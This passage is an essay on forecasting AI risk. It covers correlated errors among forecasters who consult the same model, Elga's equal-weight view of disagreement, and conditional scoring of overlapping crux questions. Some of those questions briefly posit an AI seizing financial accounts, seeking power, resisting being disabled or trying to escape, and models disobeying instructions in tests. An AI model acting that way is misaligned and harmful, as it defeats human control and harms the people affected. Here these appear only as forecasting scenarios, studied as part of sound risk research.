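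Consulting a model can still make each person more accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. But the average of many people's forecasts can get worse even if each person's forecasts improve. Suppose 50 experts each have an error variance of 1 and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.2, so their average has an error variance of 0.22. If they all consult the same model, and this reduces each person's error variance to 0.8 but raises ρ to 0.5, the error variance of their average rises to 0.41, nearly twice what it was.

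There is no good evidence yet of how much this happens. Spiro compared forecasts on the website Metaculus before and shortly after the release of ChatGPT, and found no clear sign that they had moved towards the models' answers beyond what would be expected from both becoming more accurate. The comparison had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, and it ended too early to show how forecasters behave in 2026. Panels such as LEAP could ask members which models they consulted, then check whether people who used the same model made similar errors.

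### Ann and Beth

Even when two people's errors are independent, each has to decide how much weight to give the other's opinion. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should weigh an epistemic peer's conclusion the same as your own. A peer, in his sense, is someone you would expect to be right as often as you are when the two of you disagree.

His argument starts with you and a friend judging a long series of horse races. If you thought you were 70% likely to be right whenever you disagreed, you would eventually conclude that you were the better judge, without ever checking a result. That would be absurd, so you should give your friend's judgment equal weight.

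This seems to require giving up almost every controversial opinion, since intelligent and well-informed people disagree about nearly everything. Elga replies with the case of Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable on it as she is. Ann therefore doesn't consider Beth a peer on abortion and needn't give her opinion equal weight, and Beth can reason the same way about Ann.

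The obvious objection is that Ann uses one set of disputed beliefs to dismiss Beth, who disputes them. She should treat the whole cluster as one question, set aside all her reasoning about it, and then judge how reliable Beth is.

Elga says this question has no definite answer. You can say what you'd think of a celebrity if you ignored what you had read in the tabloids, but you can't say what you'd think of her if you ignored your belief that the Earth exists, because too much else depends on it. Ann's views on souls, rights and suffering are similarly central to her outlook. She might still know that Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism, but they also disagree about whether such abilities make someone a good judge of ethics. So the equal weight rule doesn't require Ann to suspend judgment on the cluster.

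This reply lets Ann keep her opinions, but it gives her no independent reason to think she is more reliable than Beth, because if she has nothing left to judge Beth by, she can't judge herself either.

Ann will also find most of her peers among people who share her views on related questions, and these people are the most likely to share her mistakes. Elga accepts that the opinions of 99 peers who assessed a question independently should far outweigh your own. But if the 99 learned their views from the same sources as you, their agreement with you should reassure you much less.

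### Which opinions could serve as a check on AI risk?

A safety researcher could treat a sceptic as Ann treats Beth, discounting his opinion on alignment because she thinks he is wrong about takeoff speed and AI systems' goals. He could discount hers for the same reason. Someone who holds the full pessimistic bundle might also answer Joshi's demand that she doubt herself in this way.

A person's opinions on takeoff speed, goal-directedness and alignment difficulty are too entangled for one to serve as an independent check on their reliability about the others. Their opinions about how to judge expertise are entangled with these too. A concerned person may trust people who have studied alignment theory, while a sceptic may think the theory has misled those people. Opinions about institutions' past competence are easier to separate, because two people can check who knows more about how regulators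 handled aviation or nuclear power without settling anything about neural networks. Whether regulators will cope with AI is harder to separate, because it depends on takeoff speed and alignment difficulty.

Unlike Ann and Beth, the two sides have a lot of common ground. They agree on how to check forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue, so a record of such forecasts can test both sides by a standard that neither chose to favor its own conclusion. According to Elga, people with this much in common often have to give each other's views significant weight.

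So far these records don't favour either side much. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the resolved questions. People's accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose P(doom) to believe. The experts did better on AI progress, but those four results aren't four independent tests, because one unexpectedly fast improvement in language models could have produced most of them.

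Near-term predictions can test the two sides only if they differ, and such differences between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* have proved hard to find. The tournament has one question on which the two sides differ: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one (0.99/0.91). Bostrom is a prominent early writer on AI risk, so he isn't entirely neutral. The answer would also mostly be evidence about timelines. To test opinions about alignment, the two sides would need to predict something like how often new models will disobey instructions in tests that both helped to design.

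### Two cruxes that overlap

Questions can be redundant in the same way as experts. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed experts about which events would change their estimate of extinction risk, and had eight superforecasters rate the resulting questions. Two of the best were:

- By 2030, will AI systems seriously restrict many people's lives, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year?
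- By 2050, will developers have to spend over $5 million trying to disable an AI that has sought power, for example by taking control of financial accounts?

The first was worth 3.55% of a perfect oracle on average, and the second 1.59%. It would be a mistake to add these up to 5.1%, because an AI that took over a country's bank accounts could make both answers "yes". (They can also come apart. A government's automated system might wrongly freeze accounts without seeking power.)

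Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster believes the following:

| What happens | Chance | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Both events | 16% | 25% |
| Only the asset freeze | 4% | 25% |
| Only the power-seeking AI | 4% | 25% |
| Neither | 76% | 5% |

Her overall P(doom) is 9.8%. Taken alone, either event would raise it to 25%, and learning that the event won't happen would lower it to 6%. The answer to either question alone is worth 8.3% as much as the oracle, but both answers together are worth 10.9%, so the second adds only 2.6%. If both events happened and she treated them as independent evidence, she would triple her odds of doom twice and reach 51%, although her own beliefs imply 25%.

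To avoid this, organisers should ask about the second event *given* each answer to the first. If the asset freeze has happened, she gives the power-seeking AI an 80% chance, and it wouldn't change her P(doom) at all. If the freeze hasn't happened, she gives it only a 5% chance, but it would raise her P(doom) from 6% to 25%. The second question is therefore worth asking only if the answer to the first is "no". The total value of two questions is

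value of both = value of the first + value of the second once you know the first

Adding separate scores can also make the total too low. You may learn little from knowing only whether AI will try to escape or only whether people could stop it, but a lot from knowing both.

Nobody can ask about every combination of answers, since the 33 cruxes in the short round of the adversarial collaboration have over 8 billion. Organisers have to choose a few questions that seem likely to overlap and arrange them in a tree, so that participants answer later questions assuming particular answers to earlier ones. McCaslin and colleagues built such trees in their interviews. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series based on their work, pairs each of four cruxes only with the extinction question, so it can't show how much the cruxes overlap with each other.

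The overlap also differs between people. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of Arjun, who thinks in terms of general institutional competence, and Bernice, who judges a government's effectiveness separately for each crisis. If Arjun learns that a government handled one crisis badly, he will expect it to handle the next one badly too, so he learns little from a second question about crises. Bernice may need both questions. The essay suggests having people like Arjun and Bernice forecast on each other's trees, which would show whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how much each event matters or how the events are connected.
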